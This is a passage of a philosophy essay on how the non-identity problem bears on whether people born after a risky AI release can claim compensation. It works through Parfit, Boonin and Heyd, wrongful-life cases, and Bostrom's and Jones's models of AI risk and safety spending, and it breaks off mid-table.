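# The non-identity problem and compensation owed to future generations for AI risk

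## Why choices about AI make it hard to say who is owed compensation

The non-identity problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about choices that affect people who do not exist yet. Such choices often determine both who will exist and how well they will live. A person may suffer from a careless choice yet exist only because of it, since without it her parents would have had a different child or never met. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the choice left her worse off, and therefore hard to say that it wronged her. The problem belongs to population ethics, the branch of ethics concerned with who will exist and how many people there will be. Its standard examples concern childbearing, natural resources and nuclear waste.

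Decisions about advanced AI raise the same puzzle. Companies that build the most capable systems expose other people to some risk of catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, and may earn very large profits by doing so (an AI windfall). The puzzle is pressing because some writers hold that the people exposed should receive part of that wealth in return. People alive when a system comes into use can make this demand in the usual way, but people conceived after the choice seem unable to, because a different choice would have led to different people being born.

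Several philosophers came upon the problem within a few years of each other. Derek Parfit discussed it in a 1976 essay on having children. In it he also recognized that social and economic policies, like parents' decisions, affect who is born, as Thomas Bontly notes in the journal issue *The scope of the non-identity problem* (2019). Thomas Schwartz argued in 1978 that the present generation has no obligation to provide lasting benefits for distant descendants, because those descendants would not exist without the policy meant to benefit them. Robert Adams applied the idea to theology in 1979, asking whether people can complain to God about past evils without which they would never have lived. Gregory Kavka followed in 1982 with "The Paradox of Future Individuals", and Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gave the problem its name and its best-known cases.

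### How a decision changes who is born

Everyone begins from one egg and one sperm, and neither survives for long. A couple who put off conceiving for a few months would therefore almost certainly have a different child. Melinda Roberts writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Nonidentity Problem* that even a split-second delay would very probably let a different sperm reach the egg. Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence. The same is true of each of a person's ancestors, so a small change several generations back is enough to prevent that person from ever existing.

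This reasoning assumes that a person could not have come from different gametes (egg and sperm cells). Saul Kripke gave the classic argument for this claim. He wrote that one can imagine Queen Elizabeth growing up as a pauper, but it is much harder to imagine that very woman being born of different parents. *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* attacks this view. Clinics already freeze eggs and sperm and use them years later, so the same gametes could in principle meet even if history had gone quite differently. And when a doctor injects a sperm into an egg, the syringe is also part of the embryo's origin, yet nobody supposes that a different syringe would have produced a different person, so it is unclear why different gametes would.

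The possibility of freezing gametes shows only that the same person might have existed under another policy. Parfit's claim was weaker than Kripke's. He held that a person whose parents had not conceived within about a month of the actual date would in fact never have existed. A claim about who ended up worse off requires only this weaker claim, and nobody is storing gametes to recreate the same population under a different AI policy. The syringe argument is more fundamental, but anyone who relies on it must explain which child in the other history would have been the same person.

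A recent decision by the AI company Anthropic shows how far such effects can reach. At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei wrote that the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted it (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment.

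Those employees now keep different hours and work beside different colleagues. Some of them will conceive a child this winter on a different evening than they otherwise would have, and so will have a different child. If the model comes out later as a result, the firms that adopt it will hire, dismiss and relocate people on different dates, and those people will meet different partners or go home at different times. As the children born because of these changes grow up, take jobs and form couples, they will affect which other children are conceived. The share of people who owe their existence to the choice grows steadily over time, a process Parfit compared to ripples in a pool.

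Using United Nations figures, Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, put births in 2025 at 132 million, or about 362,000 a day and some 15 million in six weeks. No one can say how quickly a six-week delay at one company would change which people are born. Bontly argues, about climate policy, that the size of the effect depends on which two options one compares. Compared with doing nothing, limiting warming to 1.5°C would change people's schools, careers, homes and means of travel, and the two populations would soon have nobody in common. The difference from a 2°C limit would be smaller, though still marked. By the same reasoning, a two-year delay in releasing a major AI system should lead to an entirely different population sooner than a six-week delay in training one. Anthropic's delay was a safety measure, but like a hasty decision, it is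 an identity-fixing choice, one that changes who later comes to exist.

Jörg Tremmel thinks this argument gives far too much weight to small causes. He imagines a child born in 2020 who would not exist if a coal mine had closed, or if there had been no tree-planting scheme in 1968, no volcanic eruption to ruin the summer of 1816 or no loose roof tile in ancient Rome. But he argues that a judge would name the arsonist, not the oxygen in the air, as the cause of a burnt-out car, and that a statistician would likewise discard most of the child's history as insignificant. He compares causes to stones of every size constantly falling into a pond.

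Bontly answers that the presence of many other causes does not make a cause small. Every other body with mass also pulls on the Earth, but that does not weaken the Sun's pull. Jonas Harney, also in that issue, replies more directly that whatever happened before the choice is common to all the options, so it cannot show that the choice makes no difference between them. Harney's reply looks decisive for compensation. Tremmel is right that nobody would credit an AI company with a particular child's birth, but a claim that a choice left someone worse off depends on what would have happened to her without it, and even slight causes matter to that comparison.

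Roberts argues separately that, before the choice, any given person's chance of ever existing is minute whichever option the agent takes, so the careless option need not have improved her chances. Harney objects that a comparison requires the same person to exist under both options, and the chance of that is the product of two minute chances. Roberts's argument weakens the idea that a careless choice benefits a person by bringing her into existence, but it does not show that the same person would probably have existed and lived more safely under the careful option.

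### Depletion and the Risky Policy

One of Parfit's cases, Depletion, shows how the non-identity problem affects public policy. A community decides to use up natural resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for the next two centuries than it would have been under conservation, and much worse after that. The people who live in the worse period have lives worth living and would never have existed under conservation, so the choice seems to be worse for none of them. Yet Parfit thought, and most readers agree, that such a large fall in the quality of life must give some moral reason against the choice.

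In the Risky Policy case, the harm comes from a disaster rather than gradual decline. A community chooses between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. It picks the one that gives a somewhat higher standard of living in the near term but involves burying nuclear waste where no earthquake is likely for a few hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people. They too had lives worth living and would not have existed under the safer policy.

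AI development resembles Parfit's Risky Policy case more closely than his Depletion case because it passes on a chance of disaster, but it differs from Risky Policy in two ways. The danger from an AI system may be greatest at the start, when many people are alive who would have existed anyway. And a disaster that killed everyone would also prevent later people from existing, whereas the earthquake in Risky Policy leaves survivors who could in principle pay and receive damages.

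The non-identity problem affects praise as well as blame. Charlotte Unruh points out that if a risky policy cannot harm later people by making them worse off, then a safe one cannot benefit them by making them better off, because without that policy they would not have existed. On that reasoning, a company that delays a model for the sake of people a century away benefits none of them. Parfit did not want this reasoning to make anyone care less about the distant future, and he wrote in his essay on energy policy that he would be "tempted to suppress the argument" for that conclusion.

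### What a claim to compensation needs

If a builder carelessly drops a beam on a parked car, the car's owner is the claimant. The builder has wronged her by breaching a directed duty, a duty owed to her in particular, which gives her standing to demand redress. Her loss is the difference between the car's damaged state and a baseline, the state it would have been in had he taken care. Payment is supposed to make up that difference. This notion of loss is comparative harm, which means making someone worse off than that same person would otherwise have been.

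Courts have already heard claims from people who have no such baseline. In "wrongful life" suits, a child born with a serious genetic disorder sues the medical staff whose negligence kept the parents from learning of the risk. With proper care, the parents would have had a different child, not the same child without the disorder. Roberts reports that most courts have felt forced to reject the child's claim, because negligence law requires comparing the child's condition with how the child would have fared without the negligence, and without it the child would not have existed.

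Comparative harm has difficulties even where identity is not in question. Bontly describes a traveller in the desert with two enemies. One poisons his reserve water. The other, unaware of this, drills a hole in the can, and the traveller dies of thirst. He would have died of poison without the hole, so it left him no worse off, but the person who drilled it plainly harmed him. The usual baseline, what would have happened without the act, can therefore give the wrong answer, though the example does not show which baseline to use for someone who would never have lived under the alternative.

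The timing of compensation also matters. Compensation after the event repairs an injury that has happened. Risk compensation, such as extra pay for dangerous work, pays people beforehand for having to live with a danger, and they keep the money if nothing goes wrong. In a hypothetical case, a firm stores explosives beside a house worth $300,000, with a one in 1,000 chance of destroying it this year. The firm could pay $300 beforehand, or pay $300,000 afterward only if the house is destroyed. The average cost to the firm is the same, but paying beforehand compensates every exposed household, while paying afterward compensates only those whose houses are destroyed. Paying beforehand also requires explaining what a household has lost when no explosion occurs.

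Human extinction would leave no one to claim compensation and no one to pay it, so any payment for the risk has to be made beforehand.

The argument about AI wealth starts from the danger that developers impose on people who never agreed to it, while most of the profit goes to a much smaller group. Someone who endangers others for gain ordinarily owes them something, and since repair will be impossible if the worst happens, what is owed should come out of the gain. In "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI", Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn similarly propose that everyone who is alive at the transition to such AI, or whom it could affect for the worse, should get some share of the benefit in return for exposure to the risk. Their wording could include people born later, but it doesn't settle whether those people can have a claim.

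Amodei accepts two of the facts on which the argument relies. He writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that no choice reduces it to exactly zero. Someone might therefore be responsible for how large the risk is, but even careful builders expose people to some of it. Neither fact shows that this exposure is wrongful. Cars and power stations also endanger people who never agreed to it, mostly without compensation, and the people at risk from AI may benefit from it through better medicine or cheaper goods.

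### Ana, Ben and Chidi

An invented case can test the answers to the puzzle. A developer releases an AI system in 2027. The system has a 1% chance of killing everyone in its first year and a 0.05% chance in each later year that it runs. The developer could instead have released a safer system in 2029. The numbers are made up and are not estimates of the risk from any real system.

| Person | When they live | Danger from the 2027 system | Under the safer release |
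|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Alive in 2027 | 1% in the first year, then 0.05% a year | Would exist |
| Ben | Conceived in 2031 | 0.05% a year | Would not exist |
| Chidi | Born in 2120 | 0.05% a year if the system still runs | Would not exist |

Ben misses the most dangerous year, but he can still face a higher risk than Ana because he may live with the system for longer. If he would otherwise live for eighty years, and the system runs throughout, his chance of dying in the catastrophe is 1 − 0.9995⁸⁰, or about 3.9%. If Ana has fifty years ahead of her in 2027, hers is 1 − (0.99 × 0.9995⁴⁹), or about 3.4%. Once born, Chidi faces the same risk as Ben if he too would live for eighty years with the system running. There is also a chance of about 5.5% that the catastrophe comes before 2120, in which case nobody survives and Chidi is never born.

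Ana's claim has the usual elements of a compensation claim. She exists when the developer chooses, and her loss is measured against the life she would have had under the safer release. That loss is the additional danger minus whatever she gained from having the system two years earlier. If the early system cures an illness that would have killed her in 2028, she may have no loss.

No such calculation is possible for Ben, because he would not have existed if the developer had chosen the safer release. He becomes a claimant once he exists, and his 3.9% danger is real, but there is no smaller danger he would otherwise have faced. Part of his danger comes from decisions to keep the system running after 2031, when he already exists, and those decisions may need separate treatment. The developer also could not have paid him in 2027, since the first year will be long past by the time he can hold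 money.

The puzzle can then be put as four claims:

1. The developer owes Ben compensation for choosing the 2027 release.
2. A developer owes someone compensation for a choice only if the choice left that person worse off than he would otherwise have been.
3. Had the developer chosen the safer release, Ben would never have existed.
4. Ben's life is worth living, and a person with such a life is no worse off than if he had never existed.

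These claims cannot all be true. If Ben would not have existed under the safer release, and existing does not make him worse off, then the actual release did not make him worse off. The rule about compensation then implies that the developer owes him nothing, which contradicts the first claim.

Each of the four claims is hard to give up. Most courts applied the rule about compensation to the children in the wrongful life suits. The claim about Ben's existence rests on the facts of conception. As for the last claim, Ben is not worse off whether existence is a benefit, as some philosophers hold, or cannot be meaningfully compared with never existing, as David Heyd and others hold. Kavka's best-known example suggests why people are slow to drop the remaining claim, that Ben is owed something. A couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is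 still worth living, and the child would not have existed without the contract. Kavka called the couple's conduct outrageous, and it is hard to believe that the child has no complaint against them.

Parfit's original puzzle was about whether a choice is wrong, and it arises from the person-affecting view, on which an act can be wrong only if it is bad for, or wrongs, some particular person. A claim to compensation is harder to defend than a judgment that the choice was wrong. Someone who holds an impersonal view, on which an outcome can be worse though it is worse for no one, can condemn Depletion without identifying a victim, but Ben has a claim only if he is a victim. Roberts makes a related point about reparations for slavery. The enslaved were undoubtedly wronged, but philosophers still dispute whether descendants conceived afterwards can claim compensation for what Andrew Cohen calls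 "a wrong that was a condition of her existence". Similarly, the 2027 release may be wrong because of what it does to Ana, and the developer may owe her a good deal without owing Ben anything.

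## The view that people have no claim over a choice that brought them into existence

The most direct answer to the puzzle is that the developer owes Ben nothing for choosing the 2027 release. Philosophers who defend this answer admit it sounds harsh, but they argue that the alternatives are worse, because a person seems to lose something only if she would otherwise have had it.

Thomas Schwartz argued in 1978 that a government does not owe a costly long-term policy, such as conserving resources, to anyone in the distant future. If the government adopts the policy, the people alive after several generations will all be different from those who would have lived without it. If it carries on as before, the distant people who then exist lose nothing, since they would never have lived to enjoy the policy's benefits. The people who would have enjoyed them never exist, so they lose nothing either.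 The government may still owe the policy to living people, including those who care what happens to their descendants.

In *Genethics* (1992), David Heyd doubts that ethical theory extends to "genesis choices", the choices that bring people into being. He understands harm as comparative, and a person who never exists has no level of well-being to compare with, so creating a person cannot harm her. He also holds that an act that is bad for nobody cannot be wrong. He puts genesis choices in a separate category, the "genethical", where acts are neither wrong nor permissible.

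Melinda Roberts points out in *The Nonidentity Problem* that some of Heyd's wording suggests an even broader conclusion, that parents who could have given the same child a better life do that child no wrong if they were also free not to have the child. This is hard to accept, but the case against compensating Ben does not need it, because he would not have existed under the safer release.

Heyd limits the view to people whose existence depends on the choice. Suppose a woman buries broken glass in a wood, and doing so changes when she conceives a child. The glass does not leave that child worse off than he would have been, but it can injure a neighbour's child who would have existed anyway, and so leave that child worse off. Some people conceived soon after the 2027 release are in the same position as the neighbour's child. A baby conceived on a remote island on the night of the release would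 probably have existed under the safer release too, so she can say that the early release left her worse off. Fewer of the people conceived each year will be in this position as the effects of the release spread.

### Boonin's five premises

David Boonin's book *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014) contains the most detailed defence of the view. His main case, which Risberg (2022), in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, retells, concerns a woman called Wilma. If she conceives now, she will have a daughter, Pebbles, who will be incurably blind but whose life will be worth living. If she first takes a harmless pill every day for two months, she will have a different child, a healthy son called Rocks. Wilma finds the pill inconvenient and conceives at once. Most people think she acts wrongly, yet Boonin derives the opposite from five premises:

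1. Conceiving now does not make Pebbles worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. An act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than she would otherwise have been.
3. Conceiving now harms nobody other than Pebbles.
4. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody.
5. An act that wrongs nobody is not morally wrong.

It follows that Wilma does nothing wrong. Boonin calls this the Implausible Conclusion and accepts it. He allows that a premise may not be true exactly as worded, but he argues that when a critic finds a fault in one, either a slightly weaker premise will support the same conclusion, or the critic's correction will have consequences that are harder to believe than the Implausible Conclusion.

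The philosopher Molly Gardner rejects the second premise. She counts Pebbles's blindness as a harm because Pebbles would be better off if she existed and could see, even though Wilma had no way to bring that about. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, replies that everyone would also be better off existing without being mortal, so on Gardner's account all parents harm their children by conceiving them. He adds that calling the blindness a harm would not give Pebbles a grievance. If Wilma had blinded a sighted Pebbles after birth, Pebbles could reasonably resent it and demand an apology and compensation. But Wilma did the best she could have done for Pebbles, so Boonin sees no ground for either demand. He also thinks it doesn't help to say that Wilma violated her child's right, because a child who is glad to be alive would presumably waive any right that would have prevented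 her existence.

Boonin also has to explain why so many people feel sure that Wilma acts wrongly. In ordinary life, an act that leads to a person being badly off has usually made that person worse off than she would have been, so people learn to treat being badly off as a sign of having been made worse off. In cases like Wilma's, the act leads to someone being badly off without making her worse off. Readers find it hard to keep this unusual feature "present before our mind's eye", so they respond as they would to an ordinary injury. Boonin thinks that once they see the confusion, they should be more willing to give up the judgment that Wilma acts wrongly.

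Roberts objects that philosophers have had the distinction clearly in mind since Parfit and still think choosing Depletion is wrong. This counts against Boonin, but not decisively, because a mistaken judgment can persist after the confusion behind it is cleared up, as a visual illusion can persist in someone who has measured the lines. Still, Boonin lacks independent evidence that the judgment comes from this confusion rather than from a sound moral principle that his premises leave out.

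*Why Wear Blinders?* (2019) makes explicit that Boonin's conclusion also has two conditions. The person would not have existed without the choice, and the choice harms nobody else. The 2027 release does not meet the second condition, because it endangers Ana and everyone else already alive, so Boonin's argument does not show that the release is permissible. The argument still threatens Ben's claim, because the first, second and fourth premises, applied to Ben alone, imply that the release does not wrong him.

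### Lives not worth living

Heyd and Boonin disagree about people whose lives are so bad that never existing would seem preferable. Heyd holds that comparing a life with non-existence makes no sense, however terrible the life is, so creating such a person is still not wrong. Boonin restricts his conclusion to lives that are not "worse than no life at all". But he goes further than Heyd on lives worth living, because he calls the choice to create them "not morally wrong" and does not, as Heyd does, place that choice in a category outside ordinary permission.

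Risberg argues that Boonin's premises commit him to a further conclusion. In Risberg's variant, Wilma skips the pill and has a daughter, Dora, who suffers greatly throughout her life from an incurable disease. If Dora had never existed, she would have had no level of well-being, not even zero, so she would not have been better off. By the second premise, Wilma has therefore not harmed her. The remaining premises then imply that Wilma did nothing wrong, which is very hard to believe.

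Boonin could say that people who never exist have a well-being of zero, which would make Dora worse off for existing. But then Rocks, who never exists, also has a well-being of zero and would have been better off alive, so Wilma's choice of Pebbles harms Rocks and the third premise fails. As a reviewer of Risberg's article, Boonin suggested instead that an act can also harm someone by making her exist in a condition not worth existing in, when she would otherwise not have existed in such a condition. Risberg replies with a version in which Wilma, had she not conceived at once, would have conceived an equally miserable Dora an hour later. Dora would have existed in that condition anyway, so the revised premise again implies that Wilma does not harm her.

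Dropping the clause about what would otherwise have happened would deal with the hour's delay. Risberg objects that the definition would then join two unrelated ideas of harm, one comparative and one not. That is untidy, but many people would accept it sooner than accept that Dora has no complaint. Boonin would also have allowed one kind of harm that requires no comparison, so he would need a reason for drawing the line at lives not worth living instead of somewhat higher. The difference between Boonin's view and Heyd's could matter for AI. If someone used a powerful system to keep later-born people in constant torment, Boonin's view as he intends it would give those people a claim, while Heyd's would give them none over the choice that led to their existence.

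### The slave child and wrongful life suits

Kavka's slave child is a hard case for this view. The child's life is worth living, so both versions of the view imply that the couple do not wrong him by conceiving him for sale. A defender can soften this implication by separating the contract and the conception from what happens after the birth. The couple hand the child over instead of keeping him, and the buyer holds him in slavery instead of freeing him. Both acts make an existing child worse off, so he has a claim against the couple and the buyer for those acts, but not for the contract or the conception.

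Part of the outrage is a response to those later acts. To set those acts aside, suppose that the couple die just after the birth, before they can hand the child over, and the buyer's agents collect him. The couple have then done nothing to the child except conceive him under the contract. The view implies that if he later sues their estate, he should lose. Many people will think that the couple still wronged him, and they need an account of wronging that does not depend on making someone worse off.

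Judges have faced a milder version of this problem in wrongful life suits, where most have rejected the child's claim because there is no baseline against which to measure the harm. Parents have an easier case when they sue on their own behalf, since they existed before the negligence and can identify costs they would otherwise have avoided.

A few American courts have allowed part of a child's claim for being born with a disability. In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), a specialist told a couple that their first daughter, Hope, had normal hearing when she had hereditary deafness. Before learning the truth, they conceived a second daughter, Joy, who was also deaf. The Supreme Court of California refused Joy general damages, which compensate for suffering and lost enjoyment of life, because it saw no rational way to compare being born deaf with not being born. But it allowed her to seek the extra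 costs of specialised teaching, training and hearing equipment. The judges thought it would be illogical to let only the parents recover those costs, since the child's care might then depend on whether the parents had sued. Courts in Washington and New Jersey soon took a similar approach.

The compromise is hard to justify by comparative harm. Joy would have had no hearing costs if she had never existed, but she would have had no life either. Justice Stanley Mosk wrote in dissent that it was inconsistent to allow one kind of damages and refuse the other for the same wrong. The California court awarded damages for a need whose cost it could measure. Ben could ask for something similar, such as the cost of protecting himself from the system, but his case would be weaker than Joy's. Her parents could have claimed her costs themselves, while no living person has an equivalent claim to the cost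 of protecting Ben.

### AI policy when only living people count

If later-born people have no claim over the release, one might try to settle AI policy by the interests of people already alive. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what that would mean for superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. He compares launching it now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average living person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at about that of a healthy 20-year-old today, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

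(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97%. For the general formula, let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of life in each case. With a constant yearly risk *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so its quality-adjusted value is *q*/*m*. Launching is better when (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ exceeds *q*₀/*m*₀, which rearranges to

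*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the medical assumption, as Bostrom's own figures show:

| Life expectancy after launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds this option. Each year of waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but the average living person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, it is more than nine years, and with 5% it is best to launch immediately. Discounting later years at 3% a year generally lengthens the best delay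 if life after the launch is no better than before. In a more detailed model, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, and the best plan is often to develop it quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

In the invented case, the model's result depends on whether the danger ends at launch or continues. If the 2027 release carries only its 1% risk at launch and the 2029 release is perfectly safe, launching in 2027 gives the average living person about 1,386 expected years, against about 1,334 for waiting, because nearly 5% of people would die during the two-year wait. If the 2027 system also carries a 0.05% risk in every later year and runs indefinitely, expected life under the early release drops to about 815 years. Waiting is then much better, because a small yearly risk adds up over lives that might last centuries. Neither calculation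 includes Ben's or Chidi's life.

Bostrom adopts this stance to see what follows from it, without endorsing it as the whole truth about ethics. He leaves for later work an analysis that counts possible future generations, and writes that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. He also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks these disclaimers are not enough and Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. He also objects that the model mostly counts years of well-being and ignores what people actually want. He suspects few people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, and argues that the concern of the old for the young and of the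 young for the old roughly cancel out. But Bostrom includes only living relatives, whereas Häggström cares about future generations too. Häggström would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched such a system, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

The objection about preferences is especially strong because it applies even if later-born people have no moral claim. If Ana wants humanity to continue after her death, extinction frustrates that wish, and a policy based on living people's interests should take the wish into account. The 97% figure therefore follows from counting only the length and quality of living people's lives, which is a narrower position than Schwartz's, Heyd's or Boonin's.

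The formula has a further weakness because, as Bostrom notes, *x* can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of living people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass the same test as a 96% chance of killing everyone. Few people would think the survivors' gains justified those certain deaths. The model also treats death as the worst result of a failed launch, so it leaves out the possibility that people survive in conditions worse than death.

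The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also starts with living people alone, but he assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much a society should spend on making it safer. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. How much to spend then depends on how far the money reduces the risk. If *s* is the share of GDP spent each year, Jones's condition for the best amount is

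*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

He puts the value of a remaining life at 180 times yearly consumption and the risk at 1%. He cautiously assumes that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size, an effectiveness of 0.01. Multiplying 0.01, 0.01 and 180 gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP a year.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations that varied the total risk from zero to 2% and made widely different assumptions about how much of it money could remove. With no weight on future generations, the best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of the simulations, and the average was 8.1%. In a third of them it was zero, mainly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The case for safety spending therefore requires some evidence that it works, but no duty to people who do not yet exist. Adding a future population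 the size of the present one, and valuing each of those lives twice as much because all of it lies ahead, raised the average to 18.4%.

If a government followed Jones's advice, Ben would benefit too, because a precaution that stops a system from killing Ana in 2040 also stops it from killing him. But he would benefit as a bystander, and could not complain on his own account if the government had spent nothing before he was conceived. The view would also give him no share of a payment that Ana received for her exposure. And precautions taken for Ana's sake would not protect him from every danger. If a safeguard cost a great deal now and reduced the risk only after 2120, when Ana and everyone else now alive might be dead, their own safety would give them no reason to pay for it, and Chidi would have no claim that they should.

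## The view that the choice is wrong but wrongs no one

Chidi may have no claim on living people to pay for a safeguard that starts to work in 2120, but they could still be wrong to refuse. On an impersonal view, refusing can be wrong, as Depletion is, even if there is no identifiable victim. It is harder to see how such a view could support a debt to Chidi or Ben.

### Principle Q and the two medical programmes

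In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. She gives him a bad start, though his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Her decision is not worse for her son, yet Parfit thinks it would have been better if she had waited. He explains this with a principle he calls Q. On this principle, if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived.

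Some people find Q offensive. When a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man whose mother had been 14 at his birth wrote angrily to *The Times*, asking whether it would have been better if he had never been born. Q implies that it would, because a child born later would probably have had a better life. Parfit says he could accept this about himself. Q does not imply that the man's life is bad, or that he or his mother ought to regret it.

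Suppose that under the safer release another child, Bea, would have been conceived in 2031 instead of Ben, with a life like his but without the 3.9% danger. Q compares outcomes, not chances, so it needs a small extension to cover the lives that Ben and Bea could expect. Extended this way, Q implies that the history containing Bea is better, although the early release is not worse for Ben.

Parfit tests this way of thinking with two medical programmes. Some pregnant women have condition J, which will disable the child they are carrying unless they take a simple treatment. Other women have condition K, which causes the same disability in any child they conceive while they have it. K has no treatment but always disappears within two months. One programme would test pregnant women for J and treat those who have it. The other would test women for K before they conceive and advise those who have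 it to wait. Each would result in 1,000 children a year being born without the disability instead of with it, and there is money for only one.

If the government cancels the pregnancy tests, it makes particular children worse off, because treatment would have spared them the disability. But if it cancels the tests before conception, the disabled children who are born would otherwise never have existed. Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile. Neither group of disabled people would be worse off than the other, and the possibility of a cure would only have made the first group luckier. If the tests before conception prevented a few more cases, he would fund them instead.

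He calls this the No-Difference View, on which a bad effect on later lives matters just as much when it is worse for no particular person. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, quotes Tim Mulgan's formulation, on which someone who believes the same people will live whatever she chooses, and then learns otherwise, should deliberate exactly as before. Jonsson also gives a small version of Depletion with one person in each period. Under conservation everyone has a well-being of 2, while under depletion the first two people have 3 and everyone afterwards has 1. After four periods both policies total 8. From the fifth period on, conservation has the higher total, and on the No-Difference View it does not matter that the fifth person would be someone different under each policy.

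The equal value of the two programmes does not settle who could complain if they were not run. Suppose a hospital had undertaken to run both and negligently ran neither. A child whose mother had condition J could say that the hospital had deprived her of an ordinary life, and could ask it to pay for her care, but a child whose mother had condition K could not say this. So the No-Difference View might be right about which programme to fund but wrong about compensation.

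Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, gives another reason to think that such choices wrong nobody. Sarah decides to have a child, though any child of hers would die at 40 from a disease with no earlier symptoms. Clare conceives a child who will have the same disease, though if she had waited two months she would have had a different child who would live to 80. Most people think that Sarah does nothing wrong and Clare does. But both treat the child they actually have in the same way, so Clare's choice must be wrong because she could have had a different child with a better life.

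The same reasoning applies to Ben. If nobody could have built a safer system, the developer would have treated him in the same way, and the release might have been acceptable. The objection to the release is that Bea could have had a safer life. One might reply that whether an act wrongs a person can depend on the options the agent turned down. For example, a surgeon wrongs a patient by choosing a dangerous operation when a safe one would have worked. But that patient could have had the safe operation, whereas Ben could not have had Bea's life.

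Boonin agrees that these choices can make things go much worse, but denies that this makes them wrong. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some other act would be worse for nobody and have no other moral flaw. That seems right about Wilma if taking the pill is no burden to her. Parfit's principle does not settle whether the 2027 release is wrong, because some people already alive would die during a two-year wait for lack of a medicine the system could have found. Someone who holds an impersonal view can still condemn the release, but only after weighing those deaths against the gains from waiting.

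### Populations of different sizes

Q is silent about extinction, because a catastrophe that kills everyone changes how many people ever live. Parfit hoped for a wider theory that would also cover such cases. Two simple candidates rank populations by their total or their average well-being, where zero marks a life that is only just not worth living:

| Population | People | Well-being of each | Total | Average |
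|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Z | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 |

The total view ranks Z higher and the average view ranks A higher. On the total view, however good the lives in A are, some larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that some philosophers do not find it repugnant, and that others think almost every credible theory leads to some version of it.

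The average view avoids that problem but has others. Adding one very happy person, at level 9, to population A lowers the average from 10 to about 9.9, so on this view having that child makes things worse. If ten people live in torment at −10, adding ten more at −9 raises the average to −9.5, so on this view it is an improvement. The total and average views also differ on extinction. If all later generations would live as well as the present one, losing them would greatly reduce total welfare but leave the average unchanged.

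John Broome's critical-level view scores a population by adding up how far each person's welfare is above or below a fixed level. If that level is 2, ten people at welfare 10 (population A) score 10 × (10 − 2) = 80, and 200 people at welfare 1 (population Z) score 200 × (1 − 2) = −200, so A is better. But ten people in torment at −10 score 10 × (−10 − 2) = −120, so on this view they are also a better population than Z, even though every life in Z is worth living. Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.

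By 2017 Parfit thought he had been mistaken to rely on impersonal principles such as Q. He held that a person who comes into existence with a good life receives an "existential benefit", even though never existing would not have been worse for her. Under his Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the people are different. The outcome of Clare's choice is in one way worse because her child gains 40 years of life, and the child she could have had would have gained 80.

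To avoid the repugnant conclusion, Parfit counted both the total benefit and the benefit to each person. He compared a million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion people at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total, but each person in it has a thousandth as much. Parfit thought the loss to each person mattered more. He gave no general rule for the trade-off, and Roberts objects that nobody can test principles of this kind until someone says how to balance their parts.

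Parfit also used the Wide Principle against a compromise he called the Two-Tier View, on which bad effects count for less when they are worse for nobody. He considered three outcomes, with the figures showing how long each person lives:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
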